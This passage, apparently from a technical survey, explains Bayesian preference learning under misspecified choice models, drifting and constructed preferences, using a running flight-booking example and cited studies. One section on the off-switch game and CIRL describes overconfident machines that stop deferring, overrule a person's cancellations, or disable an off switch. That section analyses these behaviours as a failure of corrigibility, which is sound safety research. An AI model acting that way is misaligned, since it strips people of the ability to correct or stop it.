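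Most of CAPE's score comes from its prior, though. Giving everyone the average profile scores 75.5% without asking anything, so the five questions add only about five points. Choosing them adaptively adds even less, since five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones. Without the learned correlations, CAPE stayed close to the average profile however many questions it asked.

None of this tests consistency, because CAPE never repeats a question. It infers the preferences it doesn't ask about from correlations among other users, so it would probably misjudge someone who likes both jokes and formal definitions. The simulated users also gave steadier answers than real people would.

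### What exploring costs the user

Exploring means sometimes showing people things they probably won't like. In the flight example, a price-first customer's chance of accepting is 0.4 lower when the assistant shows a fast flight. An assistant at 43% needs to show such a customer about five more fast flights before the expected evidence makes it 99% sure that they are price-first, and the customer accepts about two fewer flights as a result. A speed-first customer gains from the same trials, and afterwards accepts one more flight in every five. Someone who is about to stop travelling has little reason to put up with the trials.

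Experimenting can cost much less than failing to learn. In a pricing example from Harrison and colleagues, the short-sighted seller loses about 5% of the best possible revenue on average, or the revenue from roughly 100 customers out of 2,000. If the seller instead sets a test price whenever its belief gets close to 2/3, the point where learning stops, the loss falls to the revenue from about four customers. This fix requires knowing where learning stops, which is easy to calculate for two demand curves but much harder for a rich set of preferences.

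Slivkins and colleagues also raise a concern about fairness, since the users who see the experiments bear the burden while most of the benefit goes to later users. A personal assistant avoids part of this problem because the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit, as long as they keep using it.

The company that runs the system may also prefer not to explore. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who discover their tastes by trying goods in bundles. Recommending what is already popular slows their learning by repeating the same combinations, while deliberately varying the bundles speeds it up. A dominant seller can do either, and may choose to slow learning if that protects its existing products.

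## When the model of choice is wrong

Suppose a travel site always lists the cheaper flight first. Five times in twelve, a customer who puts speed first takes the first flight on the list without reading further. Otherwise she chooses according to her preference and takes the cheaper flight 40% of the time. Overall she takes it 65% of the time, since 5/12 + 7/12 × 0.4 = 0.65.

Her assistant knows nothing about this habit, so it still doubles the odds for price-first after each cheaper flight and divides them by three after each faster one. After 100 choices in the expected proportions, the likelihood ratio is

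2⁶⁵/3³⁵ ≈ 737.

An assistant that started at even odds is now 99.9% sure that she is price-first.

More data make this worse. Each choice adds, on average, 0.65 ln 2 − 0.35 ln 3, or about 0.066 nats, of evidence for price-first, the wrong preference, so after 1,000 typical choices the odds in its favour are about 5 × 10²⁸ to 1. The chance that the evidence favours price-first rises from 51% after ten choices to 77% after 100 and over 99% after 1,000.

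In the long run, the evidence favours price-first if the customer takes the cheaper flight more than 61.3% of the time, which happens if she blindly takes the first flight more than about 36% of the time. If her habit were weaker than that, the assistant would only take longer to learn what she prefers.

Designers of search engines call this problem position bias. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) explains that if a model of clicks leaves out an item's position, the effect of position ends up in the error term. The errors are then correlated with the items' features, because earlier rankings put some kinds of item at the top. A careful user may also take the first item. In *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), even a perfectly rational user responds to position, because she can learn something about the items from their order.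 Someone who trusts the site to put the best flight first might behave just like the customer above.

### Where the posterior goes instead

The assistant's model is misspecified because neither candidate predicts that the customer will take the cheaper flight 65% of the time. Price-first comes closer, with a KL divergence of 0.061 nats from her actual choices, compared with 0.127 for speed-first. Each choice therefore adds, on average, 0.066 nats of evidence for price-first, even though it is the wrong answer.

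For a finite list of candidates, the earlier convergence proof still works if the best-fitting candidate, θ*, replaces the true preference. K(θ) is the KL divergence of θ's predictions from the true choice frequencies, and θ* is the candidate with the smallest K. Each choice changes the log-odds of any other candidate θ against θ* by K(θ*) − K(θ) on average. This is negative, so the posterior probability of θ* goes to 1. If the model is correct, θ* is the true preference.

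Robert Berk published an early version of this result in 1966. He showed that the posterior concentrates on an "asymptotic carrier", the set of candidates that fit best. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes his restrictions on the likelihoods and the parameter space as rather strong. If several candidates tie for the best fit, the posterior need not settle on one of them, as with the assistant that kept switching between 0.8 and 0.2.

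Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a much more general version, which also gives a rate of convergence. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- The best-fitting candidate has a finite KL divergence from the truth, and the likelihood ratio of any other candidate to it has a finite expected value.
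- The prior gives enough probability to candidates that fit almost as well as the best one.
- The set of candidates is not too complex, which they measure by how many convex sets it takes to cover the candidates at a given distance from the best one.

The last two play the same roles as Schwartz's two conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that it isn't enough for the prior to give some probability to every set of nearly best-fitting candidates.

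When the model of choice is wrong, the posterior may never settle, even if one candidate fits best. For example, a customer picks at random between a cheaper and a faster flight. The assistant's candidates for the probability that the customer picks the cheaper one are 0.8 and the sequence 0.19, 0.199, 0.1999 and so on, each with half the prior probability of the one before. The best fit is 0.8, because the others are all slightly further from one half. But some of the others fit almost as well, and chance runs of faster flights repeatedly make one of them much more probable than 0.8. The posterior therefore keeps moving away from 0.8 and back again.

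Shalizi's own theorems do not require independent observations. K becomes a long-run rate, the truth's expected log-likelihood advantage per choice over a candidate. He assumes that the actual log-likelihood ratio per choice converges to that candidate's rate. Under further conditions, the posterior probability of any set of candidates goes to zero unless the set has rates arbitrarily close to the lowest rate the prior allows.

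Shalizi's running example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in runs of even length. A viewer who always watches documentaries in pairs would produce such a sequence, with ones marking the documentaries. No model that predicts from a fixed number of past choices is exactly right about this viewer, because when all of those choices are documentaries, they don't show whether the viewer is halfway through a pair. Some of Shalizi's conditions concern how the prior relates to the process that generates the data, so nobody can check them from the prior alone.

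*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) confirms experimentally that learned utilities approach the best-fitting ones whether or not the model is right. It compares artificial data that follow the Bradley–Terry model with data that have the same best-fitting utilities but that no set of utilities can reproduce. Convergence was slow even when the model was right. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the typical error in the utilities only from 0.24 to 0.10. When the model was wrong, the errors in the predicted choice probabilities also stayed larger, because more data cannot remove the error that comes from using the wrong model.

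Some researchers therefore make the best fit their target. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) studies how to decide which AI model should answer a prompt. It allows for the possibility that Bradley–Terry is wrong and defines its target scores as those with the smallest KL divergence from people's actual choices. Shen and colleagues' convergence result for personalised language models also covers this case. But for the customer who takes the first flight, the best fit is price-first, and reaching it does not help her.

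What the assistant concludes also depends on what the site shows. If the site listed the two flights in random order, this customer would take the cheaper one 44% of the time, and the assistant, with the same wrong model, would correctly conclude that she is speed-first. If the choice model is right and the options distinguish the true preference from its rivals, the options affect only how quickly a learner finds that preference, but if the model is wrong, they can also change which preference it finds.

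### Narrow posteriors

The posterior compares the candidates only with each other, so it can become very narrow even if none of them predicts well. A model that does fit well can still give the wrong preference. Suppose the assistant estimates the difference in utility between the two flights from the logit model with β = 1, instead of comparing two candidates. The customer's true difference is −0.41, which predicts the cheaper flight 40% of the time, but the value that matches the customer's actual rate of 65% is +0.62. Starting from a flat prior, the assistant's 95% credible interval runs from about 0.21 to 1.03 after 100 typical choices and from 0.58 to 0.66 after 10,000. As the number of choices grows, the proportion of such intervals that contain the true value goes to zero, whereas with a correct model it would approach about 95%.

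Intervals can also be wrong even when the posterior has the right centre. Suppose another customer books outbound and return flights together and always makes the same choice for both. An assistant that treats the two choices as independent counts every decision twice. Its estimate still converges to the right value, but its intervals are too narrow by a factor of √2, so a 95% interval contains that value only about 83% of the time.

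Assuming the wrong distribution of errors does less damage than overlooking a habit that pushes choices in one direction. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner can assume normally distributed errors and still recover the right regression function when the errors follow some other distribution. For example, if a viewer's star ratings scatter around their true opinions, the shape of the scatter may not matter much.

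### How much error is too much

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about their preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. Both concern maximum likelihood, which uses the same likelihood as a Bayesian learner but no prior.

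When actions vary continuously, even a slightly wrong model of choice can lead the learner to a badly wrong preference. For any finite dataset and any assumed model, there is a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model, but whose data lead the learner to infer a preference with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In one example, actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and a preference θ near 0 favours low actions while one near 1 favours high actions. The person's θ is close to 0, but in a tiny window around 0.9 their probability density is a billion times higher than the model predicts. The window can be so narrow that the person hardly ever acts inside it, so their overall behaviour fits the model almost perfectly. But if the learner observes only the single action 0.9, it infers a θ near 1.

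Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because it puts the quirk exactly where the data are. The result also concerns a fixed dataset. If the same person kept acting, nearly all their later actions would fall outside the window.

The encouraging result is an upper bound:

expected squared error in the preference ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error is the KL divergence between what the person does and what the learner's model predicts for the true preference, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The bound assumes that the preference is identifiable and that the log-likelihood of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, the second assumption means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues say this assumption is natural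 in many cases, but they give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

The bound holds for a long history because the log-likelihood per choice falls by at least cr²/2 nats at a distance r from the best-fitting preference. The true preference's log-likelihood per choice is below the best fit's by at most the model error, so its squared distance from the best fit is at most 2/c times that error.

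The bound is less reassuring for the customer who takes the first flight. Her model error is 0.127 nats and c is about 0.23, so the bound allows a squared error of 1.12 in the utility difference. The actual squared error is 1.05, which is enough to reverse her inferred preference. The assistant that estimates utilities gets the sign of the difference wrong whenever a customer like her takes the first flight blindly more than one time in six.

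Hong and colleagues also ran simulations in which people misjudged how their actions would turn out, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. In each case, smaller model errors went with smaller errors in the inferred preference. They then trained a network to imitate ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. As they moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the network's play, the learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. But the learner inferred only one number, and the "human" was a single network trained on everyone's games. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its assumptions fail could make a catastrophic mistake without noticing.

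Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the more pessimistic conclusion that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error exceeds a given threshold. This is consistent with the upper bound, which allows large errors when c is small. If a person picks one option 99% of the time, c is about 0.01, and the bound allows a squared error of 2 for a model error of 0.01 nats.

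A newer positive result, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead restricts the kind of mistake by assuming that a single preference close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment. Given enough data, the inferred preference then works in new environments about as well as the person does. The assumption covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, and many cases where the learner has the wrong β. It doesn't cover the habit of taking the first flight, which looks like a preference for cheap flights when those come first and for fast flights when the order is reversed.

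In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested the common assumption that people are rational apart from random noise. They simulated people with systematic biases in small artificial environments and measured the learner's log loss, which is −ln of the probability it assigns to the true preference. Sometimes the learner did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. The travel assistant also does worse after 100 typical choices, with a log loss of 6.6, compared with 0.69 if it had stayed at even odds.

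In one example from Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that assumes foresight concludes that the smaller reward must be nearly as good as the larger. They also found that the learner often did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. All the people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody can look up a real person's true preference to check the answer.

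Most of this research assumes that people make decisions the same way over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning what to do.

### Options the user never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the user was choosing from, like the assistant that didn't know when a booking site had hidden the faster flight. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

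Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid environments, where the learner saw one route and had to infer what the person wanted. Some errors made the learner overconfident and others made it underconfident. The worst results came when the person's set and the learner's set each contained routes that the other lacked, and the best route was only in the learner's set. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the learner's set, and the learner infers the opposite of the person's real preferences.

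They also prove that some errors cancel out on average. This happens if the person would choose the same option from either of two sets and the learner is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. Real errors may not be this balanced, since shops and websites influence what people notice.

### Testing the remedies

The obvious remedy is to include the habit in the choice model, as an unknown probability m that the customer takes the first flight without looking. Speed-first then predicts exactly 65% when m is 5/12, while price-first predicts at least 80% for every m. The assistant can therefore learn the customer's true preference from the same history that it previously misread.

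This doesn't work for every customer. Suppose a speed-first customer blindly takes the first flight two times in three. When the cheaper flight is listed first, she takes it 80% of the time, as often as a price-first customer without the habit. The site can tell them apart by listing the faster flight first, because the speed-first customer then takes the cheaper one only 13% of the time, while the price-first customer still takes it 80% of the time. A richer model often needs more varied data, and one that allows every possible habit runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that any preference fits any behaviour.

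The assistant with two candidates could have noticed that something was wrong by checking its predictions. It was nearly certain that its customer was price-first, so it should have expected the customer to choose the cheaper flight about 80 times in the next 100. The chance that a price-first customer would choose it 65 times or fewer is less than one in a thousand. Freedman and colleagues point out that a choice the learner thought was impossible is an even clearer warning. They say a robot that sees such a choice should fall back on some safe behaviour.

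The assistant that estimates utilities would pass the same check, because it predicts that the customer will take the cheaper flight 65% of the time, and the customer does. Testing it on held-out choices wouldn't reveal the error if the site always lists the cheaper flight first. Listing the faster flight first would reveal it, because the assistant would still predict 65% but the customer would take the cheaper flight only 23% of the time.

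A learner can temper the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, so that each choice counts as only a fraction α of a choice. With α = ½, the odds for the wrong preference after 100 choices are 27 to 1 instead of 737 to 1, but they reach 737 to 1 after 200. Any fixed α leads to the same wrong preference, only later. Even if α shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of choices, the odds reach 737 to 1 after 10,000 choices.

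Tempering is better suited to a learner that overcounts its evidence. For the customer who always makes the same choice for her outbound and return flights, α = ½ gives intervals of exactly the right width. But it is hard to know which α to use. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, describe how to choose it in practice as an open question. They prove guarantees that hold even when α depends on the data, and find that the usual normal approximation for the posterior mean fails when α is around 1/√n. Predictive accuracy is little help in choosing α, since *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that tempering makes no meaningful difference to a model's predictions with moderate or large samples.

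The assistant can also include a "none of these" hypothesis, which says that neither candidate is right. Suppose it treats every probability of taking the cheaper flight as equally likely and has a prior probability of 1%. If a customer takes the cheaper flight in 65 of 100 choices, the data favour this hypothesis over price-first by about 52 to 1, raising its probability to about 51%. After 1,000 choices in the same proportions, it has nearly all the probability. If the customer instead takes the cheaper flight in 80 of 100 choices, the data favour price-first by about 10 to 1, so there is no false alarm.

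The assistant can learn from this hypothesis that it doesn't understand the customer, but not what she wants. The hypothesis also misses the same kind of error as the check on predictions, because it gains probability only if the other candidates predict badly.

### When certainty removes the reason to ask

A confident mistake is more serious if the learner uses its confidence to decide whether to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine whose objective is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to stop it.

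Suppose that booking the cheaper flight is worth 10 to a customer who puts price first and −10 to one who puts speed first, and that not booking is worth 0. Let q be the assistant's probability that the customer puts price first. If the assistant books without asking, the expected value is 20q − 10. If it asks, and the customer always decides correctly, the expected value is 10q. When q is at least ½, asking is better by 10(1 − q), which is 5 at even odds and 0.014 at odds of 737 to 1 that the customer puts price first.

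Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person is rational, asking them is never worse for the machine than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better when the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the machine is certain whether the action is good, asking is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

If the customer gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the advantage of asking becomes 9.5 − 10q, so the assistant stops asking once it is more than 95% sure. This typically takes about nine choices with a truly price-first customer and about 45 with the speed-first customer who takes the first flight. The assistant reasons the same way in both cases and cannot tell from its posterior whether its certainty is justified.

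If the assistant had to ask her anyway and she cancelled the booking, the odds would fall only from 737 to 1 to 39 to 1. It would conclude that she had probably cancelled by mistake and calculate that overruling her was worth 9.5. She would have to cancel three times to reverse its conclusion after 100 choices, and 23 times after 1,000.

A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They leave misspecification to future work.

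*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One time in ten, a programming error gives the machine the wrong sign, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than the safe action is worth, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person says and loses 50 whenever θ is 1.

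The faulty machine may be unsure about θ, but this doesn't help, because it rates the risky action as better either way. An off switch doesn't help either if the machine decides for itself whether to obey. A hard-coded shutdown works in the simplest version of the game, but not if the machine can avoid the states in which the person can trigger the shutdown. Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't apply because they assume a correct posterior, and the faulty machine's posterior won't converge to the truth.

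Later work describes more exactly what deference requires. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the machine's decision depends on just five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational person will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL machine shuts down when it should under several conditions, including that it knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a worry that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised, that a machine able to get the same information elsewhere may disable the switch, gather that information, and only then decide.

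Supporters of the approach can reply that deference is a means to an end, so if the machine has learned what someone wants, it may not matter that it no longer asks. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that correctly infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. But the paper also finds that the robot performs worse if it is wrong about which features people care about or how rational they are, and it suggests erring on the side of obedience.

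They also propose a safeguard. As Carey describes it, the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicts the orders it received. Carey replies that a machine protected against some kinds of misspecification will still resist correction when its model is wrong in other ways.

The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* takes a middle position. It shows that deference can also break down when the game has several rounds or when asking has a cost. But it argues that nobody would want a household robot that asked permission before touching each cushion, and that a machine that asks when it is unsure may be good enough, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated. One commenter describes an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes. Suggested remedies include maintaining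 several models of human behaviour at once.

The "none of these" hypothesis is a simple way to do this, and it would have kept the travel assistant asking. After 100 typical choices by the customer who takes the first flight, the hypothesis has a probability of about 51%. If the assistant assumes that under this hypothesis the cheaper flight is equally likely to be good or bad for her, asking is better than booking by about 2, and this advantage rises towards 4.5 as the history grows. But if she took the first flight blindly two times in three, her choices would look exactly like a price-first customer's, and the assistant would typically stop asking after about ten choices.

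## Whether people have stable preferences to find

Every guarantee so far has assumed that a single preference, θ₀, lies behind the whole history. The customer who takes the first flight on the list without reading further fits this assumption, even if her assistant gets her preference wrong. Researchers can test the assumption by asking people the same question more than once. People often give different answers, for at least three possible reasons.

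People may have a fixed preference but choose noisily. A price-first customer who takes the cheaper flight with probability 0.8 makes the same choice on two occasions only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The logit model allows for this noise, so it slows a learner down but doesn't make the learner inconsistent.

The customer's preference may also drift. The posterior then has to track a changing preference, and choices from years ago are evidence about what the customer used to want.

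People may have no preference until somebody asks, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. A different question could produce a different preference, so a learner that asks only one kind of question converges on the preference that kind produces.

A single change of answer fits all of these explanations, so researchers have to look at when people change their answers. If noise is the only cause, people contradict themselves as often after a minute as after a year. If preferences drift, contradictions become more common as the gap between answers grows. If people construct preferences when asked, their answers depend on how the question is asked. But people who remember their last answer may repeat it, and they forget it over longer gaps, which can make noise look like drift.

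### The same question again

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected choice. Each of ten questions came up three times in identical form, far apart and without warning. Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question.

Nearly all the changes came on four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. One offered a lottery that paid 13, 30, 51 or 81 tokens with equal probability, and another that paid 19, 32, 38 or 86. On each hard question, between 39% and 51% of students were inconsistent, compared with at most 6% on any other question. Someone who picks one option with probability p is inconsistent over three independent repeats with probability 3p(1 − p), which is 48% when p is 0.8, so the price-first customer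 is about as noisy as these students. But the figures would be similar if 60% of the students picked at random and the rest never changed their minds, and three repeats of one question can't distinguish these cases.

Later in the session, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row and were told about the repetition. Even so, 71% changed their answers. A fluctuating preference is a poor explanation for this, because moods don't change much between one click and the next. In a questionnaire afterwards, nearly all of these students reported giving different answers, and 79% said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge. Earlier, 29% of the students had also paid a five-cent token at least once to let a simulated coin decide for them. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the inconsistency was deliberate.

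A customer who likes variety would mislead an assistant. Suppose she alternates between the cheaper flight and the faster one. A logit learner that treats her choices as independent converges on the estimate that she is indifferent between them. It predicts the right share of cheap flights, but gives each flight a 50% chance of being her next choice, even though her last choice makes the next one nearly certain.

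Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their data don't rule out new random influences at each repetition. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney reports an experiment designed to separate the competing explanations of why people mix options. Adeney attributes most mixing to stochastic choice, and only a small proportion to a real taste for mixtures or to incomplete preferences. Whichever explanation is right, a 45-minute session can't show whether preferences drift over months.

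The experiment counts against the logit model in another way. In that model, how often someone changes their answer depends only on the difference in utility between the options, but differences in expected utility predicted the students' inconsistency poorly.

### Films and kidneys

Users of film recommenders are inconsistent too. In *Rate It Again*, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) call this natural noise and propose using repeated ratings to reduce it before the recommender processes the data. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* studies the same noise in a commercial film community. The "magic barrier" is the expected squared error of the best possible recommender.

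If each rating is a fixed opinion plus independent noise with variance r, no method can predict new ratings with an average squared error below r. The difference between two ratings of the same film then has variance 2r, so r is half the average squared difference. For example, if half of all repeated ratings are one star apart and the rest match, the average squared difference is 0.5, r is 0.25 and the lowest possible typical error is half a star. Noise limits how well a learner can predict the next rating, but the learner can still work out the opinion from many ratings because the noise averages out. The calculation treats every difference as noise, so it overstates r if people changed their minds about the films between ratings.

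Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order to make the repetition harder to notice. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

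On clear cases, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the second study's three difficult cases, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Given how widely individuals varied, this means two answers from the same person to the same difficult case matched roughly 80% of the time.

People's choices were less stable when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 in one case). Both findings suggest that people waver over close calls, as the logit model predicts. This is a problem for the learner, because close calls are also the most informative questions. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who is indifferent between two patients could choose differently on different days without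 any change of preference.

They also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models for two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models for two different people agreed on 73%. Models fitted to answers generated by a fixed rule agreed 89% of the time. They take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the fixed rule never made a mistake, and people with fixed priorities who chose noisily would also have fallen short of 89%, so this comparison can't separate noise from drift. A better baseline would add enough random errors to the fixed rule to match people's inconsistency on the repeated questions.

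### Ratings of AI answers

Companies train chatbots on people's judgments of AI answers, so it matters how repeatable those judgments are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, which happens to match the price-first customer's figure. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 57% and 79%, and a single gap of three days can't show whether people's choices changed because of noise or drift.

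Slight preferences were less repeatable than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". This makes the data less noisy but leaves out the close comparisons, which are more informative.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for contradictions in two existing datasets. One annotator scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. The paper also examines cases where an annotator gave different scores to two prompts that differed only in wording. Noise could explain a few of these cases, but if wording regularly moves scores in the same direction, it is more likely that annotators are constructing their preferences as they answer. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for opinions that people produce only because somebody asked. The paper can't measure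 how common non-attitudes are in the datasets that developers use most, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice in them.

### Signs of drift

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) provides better evidence of drift. It followed 404 people through at least three sessions of choosing between patients. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which noise alone would not produce. The result doesn't show why people changed. Answering dozens of hard questions may lead people to work out what they think, so the study itself may have caused some of the change.

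Preferences that stabilize only with practice are a particular problem for a learner that chooses its own questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulates people whose preferences become stable only after they have answered several questions. Choosing questions actively helped when answers were slightly noisy, but could make learning less efficient when preferences were very unstable at first. This is probably because an active learner uses early answers to choose later questions, even after those answers no longer reflect the person's preferences.

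With numerical ratings, a learner can measure noise and drift separately. Suppose a taste moves by a random amount with variance q between one rating and the next, and each rating has noise with variance r. Two ratings k steps apart then have an average squared difference of

2r + kq.

If a learner plots the squared differences against the gap, the height of the line at a gap of zero gives the noise and its slope gives the drift.

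### Following a taste that moves

The same model shows how much a learner can know about someone whose taste drifts. Suppose a viewer regularly rates crime series, and her liking for them moves between ratings. Assume that all the distributions are normal. If the learner's posterior has variance V after one rating, it has variance V + q by the time of the next, because her taste has moved in the meantime. The new rating then reduces the variance to

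(V + q)r / (V + q + r).

At first, each rating removes more uncertainty than the drift adds. The two balance when this expression equals V, which gives V² + qV − qr = 0, and therefore

V = (√(q² + 4qr) − q) / 2.

If r = 1 and q = 0.01, ratings typically miss her current taste by one star, and her taste typically moves by a tenth of a star between ratings. V then settles at about 0.095, however long the history. If her taste were fixed, the variance after n ratings would be about r/n, or 0.001 after 1,000. An endless history of ratings therefore reveals a drifting taste no more precisely than ten or eleven ratings reveal a fixed one.

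Posterior consistency is impossible here, even if we redefine it as convergence to the viewer's current taste. More ratings per week would help, but less than they would if her taste were fixed. If she rated four series each week instead of one, r would fall to 0.25 and the variance V to about 0.045, roughly half its previous value. With a fixed taste, four times as many ratings would cut the variance to a quarter.

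Old ratings should get less weight because they contain two errors. A rating from 100 steps ago still has its original noise, with variance 1, and her taste has since moved by an amount that also has variance 1. For a rating from 1,000 steps ago, the second variance is 10. The best estimate, given by a Kalman filter, moves 9.5% of the way towards each new rating. The last seven ratings have half the total weight, and all ratings more than 50 steps old together have less than 1%.

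A learner that assumes a fixed taste weights all the ratings equally. Its average squared error about the viewer's current taste is roughly

qn/3 + r/n.

The second term shrinks as the history grows, but the first increases without limit. After 1,000 ratings the total is about 3.3, a typical error of 1.8 stars, while the learner's own posterior has a variance of 0.001. Its 95% credible interval contains her current taste less than 3% of the time. It would have done much better to use only the last 17 ratings, which gives an average squared error of about 0.11. (On a real five-star scale the errors couldn't grow forever, but the learner would still be far too confident.)

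This learner estimates the viewer's average taste over the whole history extremely accurately, and that average is the fixed preference that best fits her ratings. It might be useful for summarizing her viewing over the years, but it is a poor guide to what she wants to watch tonight.

If the taste is fixed, a learner that wrongly assumes q = 0.01 keeps discounting good evidence, and its average squared error never falls below about 0.05. It would also adjust slowly to a sudden change. A new baby can make a traveller who loved stopovers hate them, and the learner would then need about seven ratings to move halfway to the new preference.

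### Preferences made on the spot

Drift can't explain the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, when they asked 173 students about the same bets in two different ways. Each pair had a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

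The students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone with a single ranking of the bets should put a higher price on the one they chose. But 127 of the students (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Random mistakes would cause reversals in both directions, but 42.5% of responses combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% did the opposite. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have a fixed preference and sometimes report the opposite by mistake, with separate error rates for choices and prices. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet. The model fits the data only if p(1 − p) is 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) can't be larger than 0.25.

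The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs where they reversed. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the reversals. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money after lengthy instructions and several chances to reconsider, and 11 still reversed at least some of the time. The experimenter then tried to talk these 11 out of reversing, if necessary by showing how someone could keep taking their money by trading the bets back and forth at the prices they had named. Two refused to change anything.

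Lichtenstein and Slovic also found preference reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1973). Of those who chose the safe bet in one typical pair, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but confirmed it, according to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

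The usual explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards too little, whereas they pay more attention to the probabilities when they choose between bets. The effect also appears outside gambling. In another study that Slovic describes, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and said how much money each was worth to them. Forty-one percent chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer.

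A learner that sees only such people's choices becomes certain that they prefer the safe bet, while one that sees only their prices becomes just as certain that they prefer the long shot. If a learner combines both kinds of data and assumes a single ranking, its answer depends on how much of each kind it collects.

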